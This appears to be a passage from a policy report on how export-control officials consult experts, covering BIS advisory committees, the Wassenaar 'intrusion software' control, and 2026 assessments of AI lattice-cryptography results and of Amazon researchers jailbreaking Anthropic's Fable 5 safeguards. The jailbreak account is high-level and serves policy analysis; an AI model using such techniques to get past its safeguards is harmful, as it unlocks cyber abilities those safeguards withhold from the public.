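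The decline began earlier, when BIS cancelled all seven meetings on its calendar from mid-October 2025 to the end of the year. The calendar lists no reason. The government shutdown overlapped with six of the meetings, but it ended almost a month before the seventh, which was scheduled for 9 December.

By then BIS had also restricted what the public could hear. *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (Export Compliance Daily, 2025), citing officials and industry representatives, reported that BIS planned to limit most public sessions to 15 minutes and require senior approval for any update from staff. Some sessions in June had lasted hours, but the public parts of the five most recent meetings had each lasted less than a minute, with every caller muted. The regulations committee's session on 9 September took 36 seconds.

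People who followed the committees traced the change to a remark at the regulations committee's June meeting, where a BIS employee told the audience that the bureau was working on a rule about subsidiaries of companies on the Entity List. BIS issued the rule that autumn and soon suspended it as part of the trade truce with China. The bureau's leaders had reason to dislike the disclosure, because a company that knows a restriction is coming can ship goods before it takes effect.

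Matthew Borman, who spent more than three decades at BIS, said the open sessions had let staff hear from people who were not committee members. Another former official recalled useful recommendations from two freight forwarders who had dialled in. BIS staff could listen to such contributions without revealing their plans for future rules.

The restrictions fit a wider policy. Export Compliance Daily's *US to Shun Export Control Dialogues, Seek Massive Increase in China Penalties* (2025) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, telling staff in March 2025 that communication with outsiders "should be very cabined-in" and arguing that BIS is a national security agency. *Mind the Gap* (Powers, November 2026) still described the Commerce Department as emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

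Some evidence points the other way. In Export Compliance Daily's *Industry Preparing for Tighter China Restrictions, Penalties as Questions Surround BIS Policy* (2025), two lawyers said they were still talking to the officials in charge of particular technologies, and believed Kessler's order covered only sensitive discussions of future policy. They said this in April, before BIS cut the public sessions. Felice Laird, a compliance consultant who had spoken at the meetings, doubted that the sessions had ever achieved much, because senior officials rarely came and she never heard what became of her suggestions. She would have accepted more secrecy if decision-makers attended the closed sessions, but she did not expect them to.

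Most of those complaining about reduced contact are exporters and their lawyers, who lose a source of guidance and some influence. BIS loses information too, because its staff had relied on these conversations to learn how its controls were affecting companies. The closed committee sessions that might have replaced the conversations also became rarer.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, H.R. 8284, would require the Commerce Secretary to appoint a committee for each of several listed topics. The committees would advise on technical parameters and on how far existing and proposed controls achieve their stated aims. A statutory requirement could stop BIS from quietly dropping a committee, but officials could still ignore its advice.

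### Asking the question and choosing the people

Asking advisers "Is this connection-speed limit a good idea?" invites their opinions of China policy. A better question for the 2022 chip rule would have been, "What is the most useful training chip a company could sell below 600 gigabytes a second, and how many would replace 1,000 A100s?" Engineers can answer that, and others can check their answer. Beckler warns that if a decision-maker words a question to get a particular result, people will discount the advice. He would also let advisers propose a better question, because they may see that the official has asked about the wrong feature.

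The official then needs people who know the subject and who would gain from exposing each other's mistakes. For the chip question, these might be a chip designer, an engineer from an AI company that competes with Chinese developers, and a supercomputer specialist from a national laboratory. Beckler suggests giving a fair hearing to someone whose view most of the field rejects, while testing that view against theory and data. He also recommends rotating advisers because they can become attached to an old position or fall behind the field. BIS limits industry members to four consecutive years.

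Advisers should declare their interests before they see any papers. Beckler reports a standard from the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, under which advisers disclose their main job, any positions or contracts relevant to the committee's work, and the source of any other relevant income or interest worth more than $1,000. An adviser on chips, for example, might own shares in a manufacturer or hold a research grant from one. Once officials know this, they can exclude her from one decision or from the whole committee, or keep her and take the interest into account.

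Officials also need to plan advisers' access to evidence. Members of BIS's emerging-technology committee must have or obtain a top-level security clearance, but can do unclassified work while they wait. Even with a clearance, an expert still needs to see the relevant documents. If intelligence leads officials to believe that a Chinese laboratory has found a way round slow connections, an adviser who has not seen that intelligence may confidently give outdated advice.

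### Handling the answer

Advisers often disagree, and a summary can hide their disagreement. Suppose seven of ten engineers think a buyer would need 10% more chips to make up for a slower connection, and the other three think 50%. The average is 22%, which none of them believes. A useful report would give both estimates and explain why they differ. For example, the three might have had larger clusters in mind.

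Beckler favours open meetings and wide circulation of reports, but he thinks advisers who serve a decision-maker in confidence should resign before campaigning against that person in public. He gives the example of the President's Science Advisory Committee, some of whose former members testified against the President's position on missile defence. The committee had also opposed a supersonic airliner that the President supported. In 1972 Nixon decided to end the White House's science advisory system, which Beckler says reflected strains with academics over the Vietnam War. He adds that some observers thought the committee had weakened itself by giving unwanted advice. BIS lets its committee members speak publicly if they make clear that the views are their own.

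Agreeing on the rules in advance would avoid some of these conflicts. An agency could publish the question it asked, the advisers' names and interests, and the unclassified reasoning once the control takes effect, when it is too late to use the information to stockpile.

Finally, the official who asked for advice should reply to it in writing. Beckler's model is the Defense Science Board. The Secretary of Defense ordered officials to answer its recommendations. In the reply, the agency could state whether it accepts each recommendation, why, and when it will look at the matter again. An official is entitled to reject sound technical advice for diplomatic or economic reasons. If the official writes the reason down, the advisers can learn whether they misunderstood the problem or were overruled, and their advice is less likely to be overlooked.

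### British advisory groups and expert networks

British departments have tried more varied arrangements. *Government and academia* (McAlary, Grama and Sigdel, 2026), a report for the Institute for Government, a British think tank, drew on interviews with more than 30 current and former officials, academics and people who connect the two. It found that there were more routes into government than in 2018, but that departments were often unclear about what they wanted from researchers. It recommends that each department write a strategy and name someone to carry it out.

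The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* describes a newer kind of advisory group, the "college of experts", a pool of specialists whom officials can call on individually or in small groups, often by video call. Five central departments had one by mid-2026, including Business and Trade, which houses Britain's export licensing unit. Business and Trade asks members for up to five unpaid days a year, while the Department for Transport offers academics £300 a day for projects lasting up to 30 days.

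A college suits export controls quite well, since the unit may need a quantum physicist one month and a specialist in drone engines the next. Five unpaid days would be enough to criticise a draft threshold but not to build and run a test, and an academic with a heavy teaching load might decline even the reading.

The Institute for Government also found that ministers and officials reorganise advisory bodies too often. Britain's AI Council began in 2019 and stopped meeting in 2023. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation opened in 2018, changed its name in 2024 and merged into its parent department a year later. These changes make it harder to recruit and keep members, and officials use a body less if they expect it to close. For standing groups, the institute wants clear rules on whom the group advises, how it records disagreement and submits recommendations, and how officials track what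 happens to those recommendations.

When time is short, many officials call someone they know. The Institute for Government's case study of expert networks found that officials value these contacts because they avoid slow procurement and allow a frank conversation. But a new official may know nobody, while an experienced one keeps calling the same people. To address this, the Ministry of Justice keeps a central network of more than 400 academics, which remains in place when an official changes jobs. The institute also recommends faster basic security clearance for academics whom departments need urgently.

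These findings are much more about academics than companies, and come mainly from interviews and departments' accounts of their own schemes. The institute did not measure whether the advice led to better decisions. Its point about personal networks probably applies even more to export controls, where the people an official knows best are likely to be exporters.

### A worked case: the control on "intrusion software"

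In December 2013, the 41 countries then in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps common lists of controlled arms and dual-use items, agreed to restrict trade in tools for breaking into computers. Researchers had found that governments were using spyware from European companies, including FinFisher and Hacking Team, against journalists and dissidents. Few people outside the industry objected to the aim.

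The negotiators had to describe this spyware by what it did. Under their definition, "intrusion software" is designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protective features. It must also either extract or change data, or alter a program's normal path of execution so that the program runs instructions from outside.

The controls covered the equipment and software used to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the "technology" (meaning know-how) for developing it. They did not cover intrusion software itself, so a dissident could carry an infected phone across a border without a licence. They were meant to cover the systems that secret police buy from spyware companies, but they also covered much of the daily work of people who protect computers.

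If a researcher in Texas finds a flaw in a German company's router, the company might dismiss it as harmless, so she writes a short program that uses the flaw to run a command of her own. The program meets both parts of the definition because it has to get past a modern router's protective features to work, and it changes the normal path of execution.

She could send the German company the program alone. But her explanation of how she built it, which the company's engineers need to fix the flaw properly, could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Emailing the explanation to Germany would be an export, and giving it to an Indian colleague in her own office could be a deemed export. If she posted everything on the internet, the exemption for published information would apply, so the wording made it legally safer to tell everyone, including criminals, than to warn the manufacturer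 privately.

Penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their networks and find weak points, use software that generates and delivers intrusion software in exactly the way the control describes. In October 2014 the computer scientists Sergey Bratus, D. J. Capelis, Michael Locasto and Anna Shubina argued in a published analysis that the definition of intrusion software described techniques common to attack, defence and ordinary programming, and so could not separate spyware from other software.

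### The American draft and the 2017 revision

The European Union put the 2013 wording into force at the end of 2014. In the United States, BIS took the unusual step of publishing a proposed rule in May 2015 and allowing 60 days for comment. The draft required a licence for every destination except Canada. It also set a presumption of denial for products that could exploit "zero-day" flaws. These are flaws the manufacturer does not yet know about, which is why researchers report them.

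BIS received nearly 300 comments, many of them from security companies and researchers. Neil Martin and Tim Willis of Google wrote that the company might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because the rule could cover emails, entries in bug-tracking systems and some conversations between colleagues. Commenters also objected to the delay, since a licence application usually takes weeks and defenders may have only hours to respond to an attack. BIS had tried to reassure researchers that the draft rule controlled only certain know-how and tools, not flaws or the programs that exploit them, but researchers replied that a good bug report contains that know-how.

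In December 2015, 125 members of Congress asked the White House to reconsider. BIS never put the draft into force, and in early 2016 the government decided to seek changes to the Wassenaar text itself. The government added security specialists to its delegation, among them Katie Moussouris, an expert on how researchers report flaws to companies. The member countries agreed on the main changes in December 2017.

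| 2013 wording | What it caught | 2017 change |
|---|---|---|
| Technology for developing intrusion software | Detailed bug reports, and information shared during an attack | Exempts "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" |
| Products for the "operation" of intrusion software or "communication with" it | Many tools that merely interact with such software | Replaces both terms with "command and control" |
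| Software for delivering intrusion software | Possibly, ordinary programs that install updates | Exempts updates that the device's owner or administrator authorises, if the result is not itself intrusion software or a controlled tool |

The researcher in Texas could now send her full explanation to the German company, because the exemption covers people responsible for fixing a flaw. Some penetration-testing products were still controlled. BIS allowed much of the trade in them under a licence exception when it adopted the control in an interim rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the original agreement.

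### Whether earlier consultation would have caught the fault

Bratus and his co-authors needed only the published definition and their knowledge of how such software works to find the fault. If the negotiators had asked five professional developers of these programs to list everything they had done that month that met the definition, all five would probably have listed bug reports. Governments employ such developers in their own intelligence agencies.

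Consulting the usual committee might not have been enough. BIS's *Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee (ISTAC)* shows that "information security" was within that committee's remit, but BIS chose industry members from firms whose products it already controlled or was proposing to control. An independent researcher who had never applied for an export licence would have been an unlikely candidate, and might not have known that the committee existed. The process for creating committees has the same bias, since under BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 730* a producer of controlled items can ask the Commerce Secretary to set one up.

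Wassenaar members negotiate in private, which was another obstacle, but a government could still have shown the draft definition to a few researchers under a confidentiality agreement. The timing mattered more here than for the A800 because BIS could have corrected its chip rule alone, while changing the intrusion-software text required the consent of every member country. Public comment exposed the problem within 60 days, but fixing it took another two and a half years.

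Some of the alarm may have been excessive. European countries applied the 2013 wording for years without shutting down their security industries, apparently because licensing officials read it narrowly. But companies with cautious lawyers still changed their behaviour. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because export rules were difficult to comply with. Researchers at the contest reveal flaws so that manufacturers can fix them. When a control depends on officials not enforcing its plain meaning, people who cannot afford a lawyer have difficulty finding out what is allowed.

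Security companies were right that the definitions were vague, but they had sales to lose, and a spyware seller could have made the same complaint. In July 2015, while BIS was still taking comments, hackers published Hacking Team's internal files, which showed sales to the governments of Sudan and Ethiopia. The company was unlikely to disclose those sales in a comment. To learn who was buying spyware and how they used it, officials needed other sources, such as intelligence agencies and the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, which had traced spyware on victims' devices.

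The most persuasive comments came from groups that wanted a control. Human Rights Watch and Access, a digital-rights organisation, had campaigned against selling surveillance tools to repressive governments, yet they joined others in telling BIS that its draft was too broad. Their criticism was persuasive because they had no sales to protect and a narrower rule risked allowing some of the trade they opposed.

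## Assessing a sudden technical advance in days or weeks

When an AI model turns out to be good at breaking into computers, or somebody finds a new attack on widely used encryption, ministers want an answer sooner than any committee or comment period can supply one. Both happened in 2026. In November a group of cryptographers took two weeks to judge whether an AI system had undermined the encryption standards that are replacing today's. In June the US government restricted two AI models less than a day after Amazon reported a possible hole in their safeguards, then took almost three weeks to lift the restrictions.

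### The order of work

Assessors first need access to what they are assessing, such as a proof, a model or the exact prompts that got past a model's safeguards. They rarely get it quickly without a prior agreement. CAISI, the American testing centre, published its evaluations of two Chinese models 31 days after the release of GLM-5.2 and 34 days after the release of GLM-5.3, based on NIST's release dates. That is a reasonable time for a full report, but a minister who wants an answer within days needs testers who already know the model.

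Next, the assessors reproduce the result. If it is a proof, they can now often check it by computer. If it concerns a model, they repeat the reported test on fresh material, then run the same test on models already on sale. If a technique works equally well on all of them, the new model gives an attacker no additional capability.

Assessors can then list which products and versions the result threatens and which it does not. "Encryption is at risk" is too vague to help an official who runs a payments system. Each statement needs its own level of confidence, because assessors may be nearly certain about today's risk and have little idea about next year's.

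The recommended action should fit those levels. If confidence is low and the possible harm is large, a restriction that expires after a few days gives testers time without committing the government. Finally, the assessors list the findings that would change their verdict and set a date to review it.

### What Anthropic's AI found about lattices

Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Nobody has built such a computer, but a spy can store messages now and decrypt them if one is built later. NIST has therefore standardised replacements. ML-KEM lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA produces digital signatures. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company,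 usually alongside an older method.

Both standards rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points, like the corners of the squares on graph paper but in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a stray dot is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in hundreds of dimensions, unless one knows a secret description of the grid.

Describing an ordinary lattice takes a large table of numbers. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use "structured" lattices, which follow an algebraic pattern and so take fewer numbers to describe. This makes keys smaller and calculations faster. A public key in the smallest version of ML-KEM is 800 bytes, compared with more than 9,000 for FrodoKEM, a similar scheme without the pattern. An attacker might be able to use the pattern too. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026), written for the security company Trail of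 Bits, explains that the best practical attacks don't use it.

An internal version of Anthropic's Claude found a way for a quantum computer to exploit the pattern. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), the outside panel that assessed the result, gives the attack's running time in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). For a lattice of *k* blocks of size *n*, the attack takes roughly *n* raised to the power *p*(*k*) × log *n* steps, where *p*(*k*) is a polynomial in *k*. With *k* fixed, the number of steps grows much more slowly than in older attacks as the blocks get bigger.

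The table uses invented figures to show why slower growth does not make the new attack useful. In this example, the older attack takes 2^(*n*/2) steps and the new one takes 2^(16(log₂ *n*)²) steps.

| Block size *n* | Steps in the older attack | Steps in the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |

In this example, the new attack needs less computation than the older one only when the blocks are larger than 4,096. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use blocks of 256. Their stronger versions add blocks of the same size, so they do not move down the table. Adding blocks also raises the exponent in the formula for how much computation the new attack needs.

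The figure of 2¹⁰²⁴ makes the attack look more practical than it is. CIRG estimates that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. For comparison, the observable universe contains about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. The older attacks are already far beyond practical reach, and this one requires vastly more computation and a large quantum computer.

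### How the cryptographers reached a verdict

Anthropic gave the results to several members of the panel on 16 November, two weeks before publication. Martin reports that during the wait, people falsely claimed on social media that someone had broken RSA, an older and very widely used system. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, recounts that *Nature* ran a speculative story on 26 November. The panel's new website then added to the rumours by promising a statement. By 29 November, CyberScoop was covering the panel's launch and the speculation together (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*).

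Anthropic released four papers on 30 November, and the panel published its assessment the same day. CIRG lists 21 members, mostly academics, who serve in a personal capacity. Their differing interests are useful. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM helped design both ML-KEM and ML-DSA, while Phong Nguyen became known partly for breaking lattice schemes.

The papers came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, so the panel could concentrate on what the theorem meant for real systems. Knodel points out that a correct proof does not by itself establish the security consequences people attribute to it. The panel used AI models to make the attack more efficient, then estimated the resources it would need. BIS could have tested its 2022 chip threshold in a similar way.

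A minister's one-page version of the verdict might look like this. The panel expressed its confidence in words, so the levels here are illustrative.

| Statement | Confidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| This attack cannot break ML-KEM or ML-DSA as they stand | Very high | An enormous error in the cost estimate |
| The results do not help conventional computers attack mainstream lattice systems | High | A version of the attack that needs no quantum computer |
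| Researchers will soon make the attack cheaper | Fairly high | A long series of failed attempts |
| No improved version will threaten the standards | Low | An attack whose cost at block size 256 comes close to that of the older ones |

The panel recommended continuing the move to the new standards. Delay would prolong the use of older systems, which a much smaller quantum computer could break. It also advised users to choose the highest security level they could support, to combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and to build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. It recommended that NIST standardise a wider range of designs, even if some are less efficient. Anthropic's other three papers somewhat strengthened the case for one alternative, lattices without the pattern.

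On 1 December Ryan told companies already using the standards to do nothing for the moment, because changing keys in a hurry might lead to a mistake that exposed their data. He expected NIST to need weeks or months to sort out the implications. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in the standards. It also told organisations to speed up the move, starting with high-risk systems, and called for a fresh look at its projections in light of what AI can now do. Officials can be right both to give a quick verdict and to re-examine the question slowly, provided they do not present the quick verdict as the result of the slower work.

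NIST could answer quickly partly because it had spent nearly a decade evaluating such schemes. It had also faced a similar case in July, when Claude found a weakness in HAWK, a candidate for another NIST standard. Before publishing that result, Anthropic had outside academics check it, warned HAWK's designers and sent advance copies to government and industry, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). It is unclear whether NIST also received the lattice papers early.

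A second, less open episode occurred in the same week. On 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to move faster to quantum-resistant encryption, ahead of a 1 January deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026) cites press reports that the warning arose from unpublished findings by OpenAI and Anthropic, separate from the lattice papers. Both companies then said that these findings posed no immediate threat to the public (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*). Outsiders cannot check that claim as they can check the lattice papers. NIST's expression of confidence concerned the results "reported by Anthropic", not the unpublished ones.

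### Testing models before release

The June case concerned two versions of one Anthropic system. Mythos 5 is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 gives the public access to the same underlying model, with safeguards that block dangerous requests. Someone who gets around the safeguards ("jailbreaks" the model) may be able to use some of Mythos 5's abilities.

Before such a release, testers therefore measure what the model can do with few or no safeguards, and then try to break the safeguards. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for testing before release, which built on earlier agreements with other developers.

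Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal" jailbreak, meaning one that opens up a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying this. But it also said that perfect resistance was probably impossible and that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, so the government knew, or could have known, that narrower jailbreaks were likely.

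### The order of 12 June

Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the night of Thursday 11 June. It shared a report on how its researchers had got past the safeguards and reached parts of Mythos, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The next day the White House pressured Anthropic, which refused to take the model down, according to The Decoder. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m.

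Lutnick's letter required a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had no effective way of checking its users' nationality. The company had switched off both models for everyone by 10 p.m.

The legal instrument was an "is-informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for exports that did not previously need one. The department uses such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, which calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal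 grounds for the letter: the power in section 1758 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against supplying the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Neither ground had supported a worldwide restriction before. The letter also treated prompting a model and getting a reply as an export, although BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Harvard Law Review calls the question unsettled. A customer with employees in Canada sued. On 18 June, a letter to Lutnick from the Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), called the order "a significant new application of export control authorities".

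A Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026) found that Lutnick's letter gave no basis for the restrictions beyond the laws it cited. In calls with Anthropic, officials said the jailbreak unlocked dangerous cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said this had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak.

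Anthropic asked Katie Moussouris, who had joined the American delegation on the intrusion-software control in 2016, to review Amazon's report. She told the Washington Examiner that the researchers had tried the technique only on known flaws and on flaws they had planted in code themselves (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). She called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Alex Stamos, another security expert, said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models (Axios, *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026).

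Moussouris also gave some support to the government's concern, saying that the prompts produced test scripts that someone could turn, in several stages, into a demonstration attack. Planted flaws are a normal way to start measuring an ability, and the lack of new discoveries in a short report does not prove that the model could make none. Testers could have settled the point by running Amazon's prompts on Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and one or two other public models, using unfamiliar code with unpublished flaws. Anthropic said it had confirmed that other models could match the reported results, but the government has published no comparison of its own.

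Axios reports that the administration dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Officials could fairly want a second opinion because Anthropic had picked her, but her politics were irrelevant to whether GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

### How access came back

Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick justified the exemption by saying that the department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that he had found the safeguards appropriate. Tech Policy Press observed that this second letter left the deeper questions about the first largely unanswered.

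On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Lutnick explained publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The technical change was a new filter, which Anthropic said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

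### What CAISI's tests contributed

The Washington Examiner reports that senior officials agreed on the June order and President Trump approved it. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives the fullest account of CAISI's part. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and its director at the time, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But the article attributes the decision to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. It concludes that CAISI's evaluations "seem to have had little influence".

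That conclusion rests partly on other outlets' reporting and anonymous sources. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also supports work on AI safety, so its readers and backers are likely to favour a stronger CAISI. An Axios source quoted by The Decoder thought the escalation had less to do with the security risk than with the government's wider relationship with Anthropic. Officials reportedly saw a "lack of seriousness" in how the company handled the release.

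Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the official reply in July before the House Committee on Foreign Affairs. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had called the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to "our evaluation" of the dangers of letting the model spread. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department. He confirmed that the order had not gone through interagency review, which he said an is-informed letter did not require.

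Kessler's answer and Transformer's account can both be true. He said an evaluation existed but did not say what CAISI had found, whether it had seen Amazon's report before the letter went out, or whether it had recommended a restriction. A few days before the order, officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, and it has released nothing on the two models since.

The only description of CAISI's findings comes from Anthropic, which said that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic did not say when they reached that view. If they had reached it about the old safeguards before 12 June, this would be awkward for the government, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

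CAISI probably mattered more in lifting the controls. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and officials on the Monday after the order, and his staff tested the replacement filter. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) lists the national cyber director, the White House science office, the Treasury's chief information officer and the NSA among the others who joined the technical talks. Meanwhile, Bessent and Wiles were pressing the Commerce Department to reopen access, so it is hard to say how much the tests contributed.

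### Britain's testers and the same models

UK AISI tested Fable's safeguards before launch alongside the Americans. Transformer notes that Anthropic's published technical description of Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's of GPT-5.6 each list several weaknesses that UK AISI had found, but none from CAISI. The British institute has far more money and staff, which may explain much of the difference. CAISI may also have reported its findings confidentially.

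Finding weaknesses before launch gives the developer time to fix them, which can reduce a risk without a minister's decision. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it has more ways to get its results to people in government. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director.

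None of this gave Britain a say on 12 June. British customers lost access to both models along with everyone else, and the letter's wording covered every foreign national, including UK AISI's testers. A government that depends on another country's models can build an excellent testing team and still have no influence over whether its citizens may use those models.

### Why one assessment settled the matter and the other did not

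| | Lattice results | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First private notice | 16 November | 11 June |
| Time until the public verdict or order | 14 days | Less than a day |
| Assessors | A panel of outside cryptographers, then NIST | CAISI and UK AISI before launch; Amazon, Anthropic and an outside expert on the jailbreak |
| Access | The full papers and computer-checked proofs | The models, before launch; it is unclear when CAISI saw Amazon's report |
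| Reasons published | A cost estimate, its limits and open questions | None from CAISI |
| Effect on the decision | NIST kept its standards and urged faster adoption | Little visible effect on the order, probably some on lifting it |

A shortage of experts does not explain the contrast. Transformer describes CAISI as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. The cryptographers' panel was new, though its members had studied these problems for years.

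Prior access explains some of it. CAISI knew the model, but the government gave itself less than a day to examine the jailbreak. The cryptographers had two weeks with the claim they had to judge, because Anthropic found the result itself and could choose when to publish. Fable 5, by contrast, was already in public use when Amazon called. Officials who feared that hackers would find the same trick could not have waited two weeks, but they could have waited a weekend, or imposed a short restriction while CAISI ran the comparison.

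Cryptographers also share a standard for judging attacks. They count the operations an attack needs and compare that number with the best earlier attack, so a designer of ML-KEM and a specialist in breaking such schemes can agree on how serious the attack is. There was no agreed standard for how bad a jailbreak must be before a government should withdraw a model, and the distinction between narrow and universal jailbreaks was Anthropic's own. Officials could accept every fact in Moussouris's review and still think the risk too high, and more testing would not have resolved that disagreement.

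The other large difference was who made the decision. NIST assesses its standards and also decides whether to keep them, so its technical judgement settled the question. CAISI advises people who may ignore it, and its tests, however good, are worth little if they cannot change a decision. IFP reports that the White House hastily set up an interagency task force when the first Mythos model appeared in April, but two months later the government still had no procedure that required anyone to hear from its own testers before deciding.

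The comparison calls for some caution because the cryptographers' verdict was easy to accept: everyone could carry on with what they were already doing. If the panel had found ML-KEM broken, companies that had just installed it and officials who had promoted it would have had strong reasons to dispute the finding, and the process might have looked much less orderly.

Officials could set both the standard of proof and the duty to listen to experts before the next surprise. For cyber abilities, CAISI and UK AISI could agree to measure how long a moderately skilled attacker needs to find and exploit a flaw in unfamiliar code, first with the jailbroken model and then with the best alternative already on sale. Officials would decide in advance how large a difference justifies a restriction. The Commerce Secretary could still act at once in an emergency, but the order would lapse after a week unless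 he had received a signed finding from CAISI and replied to it in writing. A week would have been enough in June, when CAISI already had the model and Amazon's report described the technique.

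## Weighing security value against cost

After testers measure what a restriction would achieve, officials must still decide whether the gain is worth the cost. They usually know more about the cost than the gain, but cost estimates vary greatly.

### What a control costs

Lost sales attract the most attention, but a control has at least seven kinds of cost.

| Cost | What it consists of | Why it is hard to count |
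|---|---|---|
| Lost sales and research income | Orders that go to foreign suppliers, and the research those orders would have paid for | Customers rarely explain why they chose a rival |
| Compliance | Classifying products, screening customers, keeping records | The same employees do other work |
| Licence delays | Storage, contract penalties, cancelled orders | Averages hide a few very long cases |
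| Retaliation | Another government's restrictions on goods the country needs | That government might have acted anyway |
| Substitutes | New competitors, who invest because the control guarantees them customers | They take years to appear |
| Friction with allies | Less help with controls, weapons projects and intelligence | Cooperation has no market price |
| Enforcement | Investigators, site visits, prosecutions | Budgets do not show which cases staff had no time for |

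Companies struggle to measure even their own losses from export controls. A panel led by a former Air Force chief of staff surveyed exporters for the National Academies' 1987 report, *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, and received 170 replies. Just over half of the companies said they had lost sales mainly because of controls, and 38% had customers who said they preferred to buy elsewhere to avoid American rules. The replies show that the problem was common, but not how much money was lost, because companies kept no statistics on lost sales.

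Reported delays also depend on when the counting starts. The Commerce Department put its average processing time at 27 days, while exporters told the panel it was 54. The department counted from when it registered an application, and the companies from when they mailed it. A recent comparison in TTNews set an average of 76 days for licences to export chips to allies in the first half of 2025 against a general average of 38 days in fiscal 2023. A similar difference may affect that comparison, since the chip industry's association compiled the 76-day figure from its members' data.

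BIS approved 85% of applications in fiscal 2023, so most of the waiting falls on exports the government eventually allows. Reviewing them can still improve security somewhat, because officials may attach conditions. But the panel described one American company that waited 910 days for permission to sell a $450,000 laboratory instrument to a medical institute in Eastern Europe. The instrument needed a licence because it contained processors and disk drives that factories in several countries made by the million. During the wait, a German competitor sold several similar machines to the Soviet bloc.

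SIA (2025), the American chip makers' association, told BIS that recent controls were driving many customers worldwide to non-American suppliers and prompting retaliation. SIA represents the companies that lose the sales, but retaliation is a real risk. When China limited exports of rare-earth magnets in 2025, it cited BIS's rule on subsidiaries as part of its justification.

Allies can make a control more expensive by refusing to help enforce it. In the 1980s, most would not enforce American re-export rules, which required foreign companies to get U.S. approval before reselling American goods abroad. BIS later set up an office to work with allies on controls, but several people told Bloomberg in 2026 that it was vacant.

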